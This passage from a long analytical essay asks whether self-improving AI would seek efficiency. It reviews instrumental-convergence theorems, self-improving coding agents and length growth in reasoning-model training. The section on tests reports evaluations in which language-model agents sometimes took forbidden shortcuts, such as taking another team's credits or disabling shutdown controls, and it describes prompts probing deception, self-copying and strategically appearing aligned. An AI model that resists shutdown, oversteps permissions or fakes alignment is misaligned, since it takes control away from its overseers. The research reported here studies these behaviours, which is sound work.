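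Optimal agents don't always move toward more power in this sense. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a case in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. In an invented example with the same figures, a traveller can drive to a junction with roads to towns A, B and C, or to one that leads only to B and C but lets the traveller reach them slightly sooner. The first junction gives the traveller more power, but going there is optimal only if A is the best town, which happens one time in three.

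The theorem is about keeping options open, which can conflict with efficiency. If building a program into a fixed circuit leaves it with one attainable outcome where the ordinary program had three, then the slower program serves three-quarters of random goals better. The counting argument therefore supports efficiency improvements only when they leave the system about as flexible as before.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model an agent in a universe made of separate regions, where actions may need resources and may produce them. Extra resources never take an action away, so they are never harmful. They prove that the agent will collect resources even from a region whose state it doesn't care about, provided that collecting them returns at least as many resources as it uses and that the resources allow a better result elsewhere. In their toy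 example, an agent wants to set as many bits as possible to 1, and it can burn one bit for the energy to flip another. As long as there are enough bits left to flip in other regions, it burns all, or all but one, of the bits in a region it doesn't care about.

This result is better evidence that an AI would gather resources than that it would use them efficiently. The agent in the model finds its best strategy without using any resources on the search, so faster code wouldn't help it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that practical algorithms can't do this, and suggest that a model of agents with limited reasoning might reveal more convergent goals, including acquiring computing power. The model also provides little evidence about whether an AI would try to understand people, because its agent is assumed to be able to predict how its actions will turn out even in regions where other agents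 live.

### What random desires do and do not favour

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires might be random, but still finds little support for Bostrom's list. He proves that in a single choice between any two options with different expected consequences, random desires are equally likely to favour either. By this result, an AI with random desires making a one-off choice between faster code and its old code would be equally likely to prefer either.

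Gallow reaches a different answer from the derivation because he distinguishes outcomes more finely. He counts finishing job A with the old code and finishing it with the new code as different outcomes, and an agent with random desires might value them quite differently. Installing the new code therefore rules out all the outcomes with the old code, even if doing so has no ordinary drawbacks.

Some bias remains if the agent has further choices to make. In the example of the two jobs, the old code leads to a choice among three worlds and the new code to a choice among four. If the agent's desires for the seven worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, its favourite comes with the new code four times in seven, or about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent for an agent that cared only about which jobs got done. Gallow himself accepts a bias toward options that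 allow more choices later. He illustrates it with an agent that is offered a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. With five prizes, the first is the best only one time in five, so the agent will usually wait.

He warns that having more choices later is not the same as being safe or powerful. An agent might have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that, if it survives, leads to the same choice again. An agent with random desires is more likely to play roulette, because that option leads to more possible futures.

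Gallow finds two other biases. In many simple cases, an agent with random desires tends to keep those desires, which agrees with Bostrom. It also tends to choose options that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an option with many possible results is an average over all of them, so it is seldom extreme. An option with one certain result can be extremely good or extremely bad, so it is more often the best of several. The effect may be modest. In Gallow's example with three options, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

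The effect on efficiency depends on the kind of improvement. Rewriting code so that it provably gives the same outputs in less time leaves little to chance, while retraining leaves a lot. Gallow thinks that cognitive enhancement tends to be unpredictable, because an agent can't know how it will choose once its mind has changed. If so, an agent with random desires would be slightly biased against the large improvements that Salib also expects an AI to avoid.

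Some people have told Gallow that the costs of improvement would be low for a superintelligence. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low is assuming something about the agent's desires. This is only partly right for efficiency, because how many minutes a rewrite takes doesn't depend on anyone's desires, although how much those minutes matter does.

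Whether Gallow or the simple derivation is right depends on whether the agent cares how a result came about. Gallow thinks the fine description is right for real agents, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent's desires shouldn't assume that it cares only about final results. But people who study an actual translation program usually know that its makers scored only the translations. This doesn't prove what the program's goal is, if it has one, but it is some reason to expect that the program doesn't care which version of the code did the work. For a system like that, the coarser description fits better, and a free speed-up can't make it worse off.

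### When the results predict anything

Gallow also argues that convergence can be true in an uninteresting way. If "power" means the ability to achieve one's ends without incurring costs, then power is useful by definition, but so are cost-free birthday candles. A similar objection applies to the claim that self-improving machines would seek efficiency. If efficiency means achieving more of a goal with the same inputs, then cost-free efficiency is also useful by definition.

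Tarsney replies that his results are simple but still have consequences when gaining an advantage requires some sacrifice or risk. An agent that would be better off with more power, whatever its goal, will give up or risk something to get it. His theorems do not determine how much, because that depends on the goal. They therefore support the claim that a system would tend to accept improvements that require very little sacrifice, but leave open whether it would use a tenth of its resources on one.

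They also fail to settle many choices between two improvements. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations can predict the choices of agents the observer knows so little about. In his proof for four outcomes, one option lets the agent eliminate any outcome it likes and leaves the other three equally likely. The other option lets the agent raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the rest with a chance of 1/6.

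| Agent | Expected utility of eliminating an outcome | Expected utility of boosting an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please only wants to avoid the one outcome it considers bad, so it eliminates that outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants the best possible chance of the one outcome it considers good. An observer can't predict an agent's choice without knowing which kind of goal is more common.

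Engineers often face a similar choice between making a program faster and making it fail less often. Speed should matter more for a system that needs only one correct proof from a thousand attempts, and reliability should matter more for one that controls a lift. Either upgrade could count as a gain in efficiency, since each can help achieve some goal. So even if we predict that an agent with unknown goals will seek efficiency, we still don't know which change it will make.

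Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Agents with nearly any goal would find such power attractive. He expects convergence to predict much less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful agents can't hope for that much power and pursuing power usually carries risks. Ordinary efficiency gains fall far short of absolute power, so the formal results are informative about them mainly when the gains have almost no downside.

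### From possible goals to actual machines

A theorem about most possible goals may reveal little about the machines people build. Thorstad raises three objections to how Turner and colleagues use their theorem. One is that the theorem mainly supports the claim that agents will avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues also suggest that agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they offer this as a conjecture.

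Thorstad also objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this is correct and designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would value all those states about equally and counting them is not a good guide to its behaviour.

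The example of the two doors has the same weakness. If we divide the single outcome behind the left door into nine, according to the colour of a lamp in the room, nine of the twelve outcomes are now on the left. The probability of going left rises from 1/4 to 3/4, although no ordinary agent would care about the lamp's colour. The derivation about free improvements doesn't have this problem, because it holds for each utility function separately and doesn't involve counting outcomes. But the figures of 62.5 and 57 per cent do depend on how the outcomes are divided, so they can't serve as forecasts.

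Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearrangements of that goal. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but this doesn't show that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but barely changes the chance that he commits a crime. Similarly, most of the rearranged goals may be very unlikely to arise in a machine that has learned its values from reasonably good training.

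A defender can partly answer this with an argument from Tarsney. He argues that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's preferences should think the agent is no more likely to dislike seeking power for its own sake than to like it. The two possibilities then cancel out and the bias remains. But Thorstad argues that observers of trained machines do know something about their preferences. In the case of efficiency, that knowledge may make the preference seem more likely or less likely. A company that pays for electricity has a reason to train its models to be economical, while a company that rewards only correct answers doesn't train them to be.

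All these results also assume that the agent compares the available plans and picks the best by its own standards. This assumption is easy to overlook because every result shares it. One could object that convergence is a fact about plans and doesn't depend on how a machine thinks. On this view, most plans that achieve something really difficult involve gathering resources and improving one's tools, so whatever carries out such a plan will do both.

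This argument counts plans instead of goals, but it still requires an assumption about the machine. Suppose that 100 plans would finish a certain job by noon, and 80 of them include speeding up the software. A system that picks one of the 100 at random has an 80 per cent chance of speeding up its software. A system that tries the simplest plans first and stops when one works may never change its software, and one that avoids altering its own code will choose from the other 20. The world determines which plans would work and what resources each would use, but the plan a system carries out also depends on how it comes up with plans and chooses between them.

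The claims that a self-improving AI would seek efficiency and that it would seek to understand human motives both depend on this assumption. For example, a chatbot could reply better if it first worked out why its user was asking, but if it never considers doing so, the value of that information doesn't affect what it does.

### Tests on language models

Formal results can't establish how actual systems choose, so researchers have begun to test those systems. He and colleagues published one of the first direct tests, InstrumentalEval, in 2025. Its prompts cover shutdown, self-copying, deception, hacking computer systems, hiding unwanted behaviour and strategically appearing aligned. Alparslan and colleagues gave these prompts to successive copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think.

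The overall fall between the first copy and the finished model is the net result of 13 prompts on which the judge found such reasoning only in the first copy and 3 on which it found it only in the finished model. In a preliminary comparison with a larger model from the same family, the share fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent. However, Alparslan and colleagues limited the length of every answer. If the later copies think for longer before they answer, the limit may have cut off some of the reasoning that the judge was looking for.

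InstrumentalEval measures what a model writes, but in *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) measured what models do. They gave language models seven jobs to finish on a simulated workplace computer. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut that company policy usually forbade. In one, the agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It could scale services down and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without approval. In another, it had to submit an analysis before its machine was due to shut down, and the shortcut was to disable the shutdown controls.

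Each job came in eight versions. In the baseline version, the shortcut was forbidden but useful, and the official procedure was available. Other versions told the agent it was being watched, made the rules vague, raised the stakes, permitted the shortcut, permitted it but made it useless, or blocked the official procedure. Ten models attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the state of the computer afterwards to see whether the agent had used the shortcut, so the main scores didn't depend on grading by another model.

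The agents took shortcuts in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases, and three of the seven jobs for 85 per cent. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, or 33 more runs out of 210. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

This result roughly fits Thorstad's distinction between what is useful to an agent and what the agent pursues. The shortcut was useful in most versions, but the agents seldom took it when another route was open. They took it more often when it was the only route, which suggests that some of them chose it as a means to an end. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues use their label only for the type of action, without claiming a particular cause. A model might also have taken the shortcut because it had learned from examples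 that people work around blocked procedures.

Neither test measures efficiency. Some of the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* would save time, but the scoring program recorded only whether the agent used the shortcut and whether it finished the job. Two agents that followed the official procedure would have received the same score even if one used half as many commands as the other.

The tests don't measure understanding of people either. To deceive someone, a system needs some idea of what that person will believe, and to appear aligned it needs some idea of what its overseers want to see. But the judge in InstrumentalEval scored only whether such reasoning appeared in the answer, so a model that badly misunderstood its overseers could score as high as one that understood them well.

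## Coding agents that rewrite their own software

Omohundro imagined systems that could change every part of themselves. The closest working examples are coding agents that edit their own software. A coding agent is a language model inside an ordinary program, called a scaffold, which lets the model read files, run commands and edit code. Since the scaffold is also code, the agent can edit it like any other software.

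Most of these systems improve by repeating the same loop:

1. The agent, or a second language model, looks at tasks the agent has failed and proposes a change to the scaffold.
2. The agent makes the change, which produces a new version of itself.
3. A test program gives the new version a set of benchmark tasks and records how well it does.
4. A selection rule keeps or discards the new version and picks a version to make the next change.

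The loop changes the agent's tools, its prompts and the order in which it does things. It usually leaves the language model, the benchmark and the selection rule unchanged. Salib's worry about retraining mostly doesn't apply here, because the old and new versions contain the same model.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) calls this loop "evaluate-and-select" and explores whether agents could skip the testing, which uses a lot of computation. Testing M versions on N tasks takes M × N attempts, so testing 80 versions on 60 tasks would take 4,800 attempts.

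In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), Darzi, Balija and He still test changes, but they first try to predict which ones are worth testing. Their first scaffold is a prompt and a short routine that writes a solution, runs some tests and tries once more. The agent proposes eight edits at a time, and a formula fitted to 96 earlier edits picks one to test. With GPT-4o, the agent's success rate on unseen problems rose from 81.2 to 87.0 per cent on HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises, and from 22.0 to 28.4 per cent on Polyglot, a harder set in several programming languages.

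The "budget" in the title is the number of tests in the search, which was 9,280 for each Polyglot run. It doesn't limit how much computation the finished agent uses on a task. The selection rule counts only solved problems, so an efficient search can still produce an agent that wastes computation. An agent that solved the same problems with half the computation would gain no advantage.

### Two designs from 2025

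Several of these systems take their names from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible for most real changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

They started with a simple agent that had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, a second language model read the record of a failed task and proposed one general improvement to the agent's coding ability. The agent made the change, and the new version attempted 10 tasks, followed by more if it passed. Versions that could still edit code went into an archive, and any of them could become the parent of a new version. On average, the loop picked parents in proportion to

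weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks the version solved and n is the number of working versions it had already produced. A version that solves half its tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5, while one that solves a fifth has a weight of about 0.05. Neither money nor time appears in the formula.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, included both. In their loop, the best version so far always makes the next change, and the best version is the one with the highest utility:

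U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and the formula treats any cost above $10 as $10. The test program stops an agent after 300 seconds and halves its utility for that problem. Raising the score by one percentage point adds as much utility as saving 20 cents or 6 seconds per problem.

Both teams used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix real bugs in open-source Python projects.

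| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Self-improving coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the selection rule rewards | Success, with a bonus for little-explored versions | Success, low cost and speed |
| Length of the search | 80 new versions | 15 new versions |
| Success on SWE-bench Verified | From 20.0 to 50.0 per cent | From 17 to 53 per cent at best, and 51 per cent at the end |
| Cost of the search | About $22,000 | About $7,000 |
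| Cost per task | Higher for the better versions, with exceptions | From $1.91 to $1.70 |

These success rates are low by current standards, since Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes SWE-bench as saturated. But each team kept its language models fixed during its search, so the gains came from the scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had not used in its search. With that model, the original scaffold solved 19.0 per cent of tasks and the best one solved 59.5 per cent.

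The average cost per problem that Robeyns and colleagues report, taken over four benchmarks, varied more than the table shows. It rose to $2.70 in the fourth new version before falling, and the version with the best SWE-bench result cost $2.20, more than the original. The final version used fewer resources per problem than the original by some measures but not others. It was 11 per cent cheaper and 12 per cent faster, but it used 25 per cent more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

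Efficiency also depends on how much an agent achieves. With the four benchmarks weighted equally, the average score rose from about 0.50 to 0.63. The cost per unit of score fell by about 30 per cent, from $3.84 to $2.69, mostly because of better results rather than cheaper attempts.

The same reasoning applies to the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its success rate on SWE-bench rose to 2.5 times its starting value, so its best agent could cost up to 2.5 times as much per attempt as the first without costing more per solved task. Zhang and colleagues say in their cost estimate that better agents cost more to run, but not how much more, so the agents may have become more or less efficient by this measure.

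Neither calculation includes the cost of the search. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the cost of evolving an agent from the cost of using it. Robeyns and colleagues spent about $7,000 and produced an agent that cost 21 cents less per problem. The agent would have to work on about 33,000 problems before these savings alone repaid the search, though the higher success rate might justify the expense much sooner. The same calculation applies to the chess robot's rewrite.

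### Later self-improvement loops

Many of the 2026 systems have made the search more productive. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent compare its records on two tasks, or its own attempt at a task with that of an agent from another line of descent. Using the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they raised success on 60 SWE-bench tasks from 68.3 to 78.3 per cent, while an earlier method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, reached 73.3 per cent with the same number of tests. On 60 Polyglot tasks, success rose from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent. The two searches took about 96 and 40 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

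Liu and colleagues also claim to improve efficiency, but they mean that the search finds a better agent for the same budget. They define an agent's utility as its expected success rate, so the loop doesn't reward an agent for using less computation.

A system called HyperAgents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026). This brings it closer to Omohundro's description. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) estimates that a 40-generation HyperAgents run on coding tasks uses about 49 million tokens. Such a system could in principle learn to search with fewer tokens, but this would help it only if a token shortage limited its search or its score depended on token use.

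The clearest savings come from *EMAS* (2026), which evolves groups of cooperating agents. On Game24, a number puzzle, a longer search with a Qwen model raised the best result's accuracy from 79.9 to 94.7 per cent and cut its token use from 6,539 to 3,481 per task. With a Kimi model that had already reached 95.3 per cent, accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point and token use fell by 3 per cent. Changes aimed at accuracy were more prominent early in the searches than changes aimed at cost, but this reversed once accuracy was close to its ceiling.

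This order makes sense if both accuracy and cost matter, because a group that already solves nearly every puzzle can gain little except savings. *EMAS* describes some of the changes as "cost-directed", which suggests that reducing cost was already one of the aims of the process. The result is therefore weak evidence that agents start to economise without being told to.

### Systems told to make code faster

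Other systems are explicitly asked to make programs faster. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses a similar loop but usually works on programs other than its own scaffold. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator that scores programs. Language models propose changes, and only the highest-ranked correct programs go back into the database for further work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recommends such systems for problems that researchers can frame as optimising one or more numbers, and running time is one such number.

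*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports two of the savings at Google. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also found a way to divide up the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini, Google's main language model, that made them 23 per cent faster on average. Google measured both savings itself.

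The Gemini result is a limited form of self-improvement, because AlphaEvolve can use Gemini models to propose its changes. But Google's engineers chose the problem, and AlphaEvolve improved the code using feedback on its running time, so efficiency was a specified goal. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) also specifies efficiency as a goal. It evolves programs for graphics processors and scores them on whether they compile, whether they give correct results and how much faster they run.

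Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

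Anthropic designed and ran the test and reported the results itself. It warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, and that a 52-fold speed-up on this test doesn't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative because they all had the same task.

The test shows that Claude models became much better at removing waste when asked to, but not that they would do so unasked, since Anthropic set both the goal and the measure of success in advance. Claude also did not make itself faster, because the code was for a different and much smaller model. The result does remove one possible objection to Omohundro's argument, that an AI might have a reason to make code more efficient but lack the skill.

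### Savings that the score did not reward

The best place to look for unrewarded efficiency is a self-improvement loop whose score ignores resource use, and the Darwin Gödel Machine is one suggestive example. Its original editing tool could only show or replace whole files, and the system developed one that could show selected lines and replace short passages. Robeyns and colleagues' agent also started with a tool that overwrote whole files, which they call slow and wasteful of tokens, and it soon developed similar replacements.

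The same kind of improvement appeared whether or not the score counted cost. But precise editing also makes it easier to change a program correctly, so the Darwin Gödel Machine could have kept the new tool for that reason alone. It also learned to make several attempts at a task and use another language model to choose the best one, so it used more computation overall despite the saving from precise editing.

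This counts against the broad claim that any self-improving machine will tend to use fewer resources. It doesn't contradict Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, which requires that resources limit what a system can achieve. The Darwin Gödel Machine isn't penalized for using more tokens, so there is little pressure on it to use fewer.

*SEA-Eval* (2026) provides some evidence that coding agents use fewer tokens when they repeat related tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used 63 per cent fewer tokens in the second round than in the first, and its use fell by another 6 per cent in the third. OpenAI's Codex used only 10 per cent fewer tokens in the third round than in the first. An agent could save tokens by reusing a script or notes from an earlier round, without having efficiency as a goal. The difference between the two products also suggests that such savings depend on an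 agent's design and not only on its experience.

Comparing the two 2025 loops can't show the effect of adding cost to the score, because the loops differ in many other ways. Zhang and colleagues began with a very simple agent, while Robeyns and colleagues began with one that had several sub-agents and a second model checking for mistakes. The tasks and the rules for choosing parents also differed. Zhang and colleagues tested changes to their own loop, and success on SWE-bench reached only 23.0 per cent without the archive and 39.0 per cent when the original agent made all the changes. But they did not test adding cost to the score.

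A better experiment would run the same loop with and without cost in the score. Robeyns and colleagues have published their code, so another team could set the weights for cost and time to zero in half of the runs. Both groups should begin with the same agent, use the same language model and produce the same number of new versions. The researchers would then compare the cost per task and per solved task on problems not used in either group.

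They would also have to remove indirect rewards for saving time or money. Robeyns and colleagues say that their five-minute limit probably lowered the early scores, and that much of the initial improvement came from faster editing and lower costs. Even a score based only on success would reward speed if slow agents ran out of time. Runs that leave cost out of the score should have a generous time limit, and their agents should not see records of what earlier versions cost.

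Several runs of each kind would be necessary because results vary a lot between consecutive versions. In the search by Robeyns and colleagues, success on SWE-bench fell from 44 to 27 per cent from one version to the next, then rose to 53 per cent in the version after that. Repeating runs would be cheaper on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing an agent on 60 tasks costs about $5 on Polyglot with o3-mini, compared with $350 on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

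If costs fell only in the group whose score counted them, the designers would have specified the efficiency. If costs fell about equally in both groups, the agents would have become more efficient without a direct reward for it, though this might still be a side effect of making fewer mistakes. A third group could have a fixed token allowance for each task but be scored only on success. Saving tokens would then help an agent solve more tasks, so this group would test Omohundro's argument more directly.

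Agents in the third group might come to use fewer tokens without having chosen to save them as a means to an end, because the loop would tend to keep versions that use fewer tokens even if the changes that produced them were random. To separate selection from choice, the researchers would have to examine every proposed change, including the discarded ones. If agents with a limited allowance proposed token-saving changes more often from the start, before selection could have any effect, that would be better evidence that they were responding to the usefulness of saving.

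## Reasoning models whose answers grew longer in training

Training changes the language model itself, unlike the coding agents' self-improvement loops. One common kind of training shows whether a learning system will economise when nobody asks it to.

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. It produces text one token at a time, so longer working takes more time and computation. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning on questions that a program can check, such as maths problems with a known numerical answer. For each question, training goes through four steps:

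1. The model writes several answers, each with its own working.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is the answer's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and less likely to write those in answers with a negative one.

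Unless the designers penalize length, a correct answer of 10,000 tokens earns the same reward as a correct answer of 200, so the training objective doesn't favour the shorter one.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the best-known model of this kind, R1-Zero, in January 2025. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct results and for following a required layout, and put no other constraint on its reasoning (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The average response lengthened steadily over 10,400 training steps, while accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

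Most of the later gains came on hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the three easier levels soon reached 90 to 95 per cent and stayed there. On the hardest level it rose from about 55 to 90 per cent. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, which suggests that the model spent some of the extra tokens rechecking its work.

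When the engineers doubled the cap on response length after 8,200 steps, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, length and performance both jumped. This is the best evidence that the extra length helped. A response that hits the cap before it reaches an answer can't earn the reward for a correct one, so the old cap had probably prevented some correct answers. A parallel run with the old cap would show how much of the jump the higher cap caused.

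R1-Zero may still have become less efficient, producing fewer correct answers per token. Its accuracy on AIME rose about fivefold, so it became more efficient on those problems only if its answers grew less than fivefold. But its training didn't penalize it for using more tokens. Omohundro's chess robot could use saved computing time for another game, whereas R1-Zero had a separate token limit for each question and couldn't carry unused tokens over to the next.

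### An artefact of the formula

Some of the growth in reasoning models' answers comes from the training method rather than from better reasoning. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the usual GRPO formula spreads each answer's advantage evenly over its tokens, which has the side effect of making answers longer.

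Suppose a wrong answer receives a penalty of 1. The penalty is 0.01 per token for a 100-token answer, but only 0.001 per token for a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, which tends to make wrong answers longer. Correct answers tend to get shorter, because a reward of 1 is larger per token when the answer is short. Under this formula, a model that often fails can start to give longer answers without becoming more accurate.

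Liu and colleagues' corrected method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), divides by the same constant regardless of the answer's length. If the constant is 1,000, every token in either wrong answer receives a penalty of 0.001. The method also removes a second division, which gave extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly.

They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with each method on the same maths problems. Under both methods, answers lengthened as the reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept lengthening even when the reward had almost stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO, the growth was limited and wrong answers were much shorter. In this model, the artefact explains much of the later growth but not all of the early growth. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation with a different training method, which produced longer outputs when it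 used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones.

It is less certain whether the artefact affected R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues claim only that it may have contributed, and Guo and colleagues' published formula for GRPO doesn't divide by length. But code doesn't always match the published formula. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method, and all five divided by length even though the PPO formula doesn't.

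PPO can also have the opposite bias, toward shorter answers. It usually penalizes the model at each token for drifting away from an earlier version of itself, and Guo and colleagues note that this may implicitly penalize length. So a model's answers can grow or shrink because of details in the training algorithm that nobody intended as incentives.

Liu and colleagues also found that the base model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero already wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning, which weakens the evidence from such words. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it reconsidered its work.

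Answers don't always grow longer when training doesn't penalize length. *Rank-R1* (2025) reports that models trained to rank documents earned rising rewards throughout training, while the length of their answers didn't noticeably change. The task was fairly simple, and the models had already learned to follow instructions, so they may have had little use for longer reasoning. Length by itself doesn't produce better reasoning either. In an experiment described in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), researchers rewarded longer answers directly, and the answers grew much longer but accuracy barely changed.

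### Too much reasoning

The waste is clearest on easy questions. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models can write tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary language models on trivial problems, for very little gain in accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) asked a small model trained on R1's outputs for the sum of 1 and 1. The model wrote more than a page before giving the right answer.

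On harder questions, longer reasoning often goes with lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gives results for a 32-billion-parameter R1 model on 560 attempts at competition problems, with no limit imposed on its reasoning:

| Length of output | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Under 4,000 tokens | 71.9 per cent |
| 4,000 to 8,000 tokens | 58.5 per cent |
| 8,000 to 12,000 tokens | 51.0 per cent |
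| Over 12,000 tokens | 44.7 per cent |

These figures don't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because hard problems need more work and also produce more mistakes. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found the same pattern in 960 attempts by another model at AIME problems and concluded that the additional computation was largely unproductive. That conclusion is too strong if the longest attempts were mostly at the hardest problems. The model tried each problem 32 times, so comparing long and short attempts at the same problem would be more informative.

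Another way round the difficulty is to compare points within a single piece of reasoning. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) cuts the reasoning off at several points and measures how accurate the model's answer is at each. It counts everything after the earliest point with the highest accuracy as excess. Suppose accuracy peaks at 80 per cent after 4,000 tokens and falls to 75 per cent by the end, at 10,000 tokens. Then 60 per cent of the tokens are excess, and accuracy has dropped by 5 percentage points. This method probably overstates the waste, because it picks the best stopping point in hindsight, while the model has no checker to tell it when it has reached that point.

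There is a plausible reason why accuracy would rise and then fall. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises work by Wu and colleagues, who attribute the fall to errors that accumulate from one step to the next. As an invented example, suppose each step has a 20 per cent chance of finding the right method, if the model hasn't found it already, and a 2 per cent chance of introducing an error that the model never corrects. After n steps, the chance of a correct answer is

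(1 − 0.8ⁿ) × 0.98ⁿ

The model's accuracy is 61 per cent after 5 steps, peaks at 73 per cent after 11 and falls to 36 per cent after 50. If a more capable model has a 50 per cent chance of finding the method at each step, its accuracy peaks at 88 per cent after 5 steps. Wu and colleagues likewise found that the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. Better models could therefore need fewer tokens even if nobody, including the model, is trying to save tokens.

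Some long, incorrect answers may result from a model thinking too little about each idea. *The Deterministic Horizon* also cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which incorrect answers used 225 per cent more tokens than correct ones and switched between lines of thought 418 per cent more often. A model that keeps abandoning good approaches wastes tokens, but stopping it sooner would not necessarily help it solve the problem.

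### Charging for length

Designers can make brevity worthwhile by putting a price on tokens, much as Robeyns and colleagues put money and time into the score of their coding agent. The simplest version gives a correct answer of length L a reward of 1 − λL and a wrong answer a reward of 0, where λ is the charge per token. If a model answers correctly with probability p(L) when it writes L tokens, its expected reward is

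p(L) × (1 − λL)

Suppose λ is 0.0001 and the model can write either 1,000 or 4,000 tokens. A correct short answer earns 0.9 and a correct long one earns 0.6. The best choice depends on how much the extra reasoning improves the chance of being right:

| Question | Expected reward, 1,000 tokens | Expected reward, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: 95 per cent correct if short, 99 per cent if long | 0.86 | 0.59 |
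| Hard: 30 per cent correct if short, 80 per cent if long | 0.27 | 0.48 |

With these numbers, the short answer scores higher unless the long one is more than 1.5 times as likely to be correct. If the penalty is ten times smaller, the long answer scores higher on both questions. By setting the penalty, designers decide how much accuracy the model should give up to save a token, whether or not they think of it that way.

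*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) shows why a fixed length penalty usually sacrifices some accuracy. Its objective, accuracy minus λL, is slightly different in that it also penalizes the length of wrong answers. The best length under this objective is where one more token adds exactly λ to accuracy. If accuracy is still rising there, the model stops before it reaches its best performance. The paper proposes rewarding length early in training and penalizing it once accuracy has levelled off.

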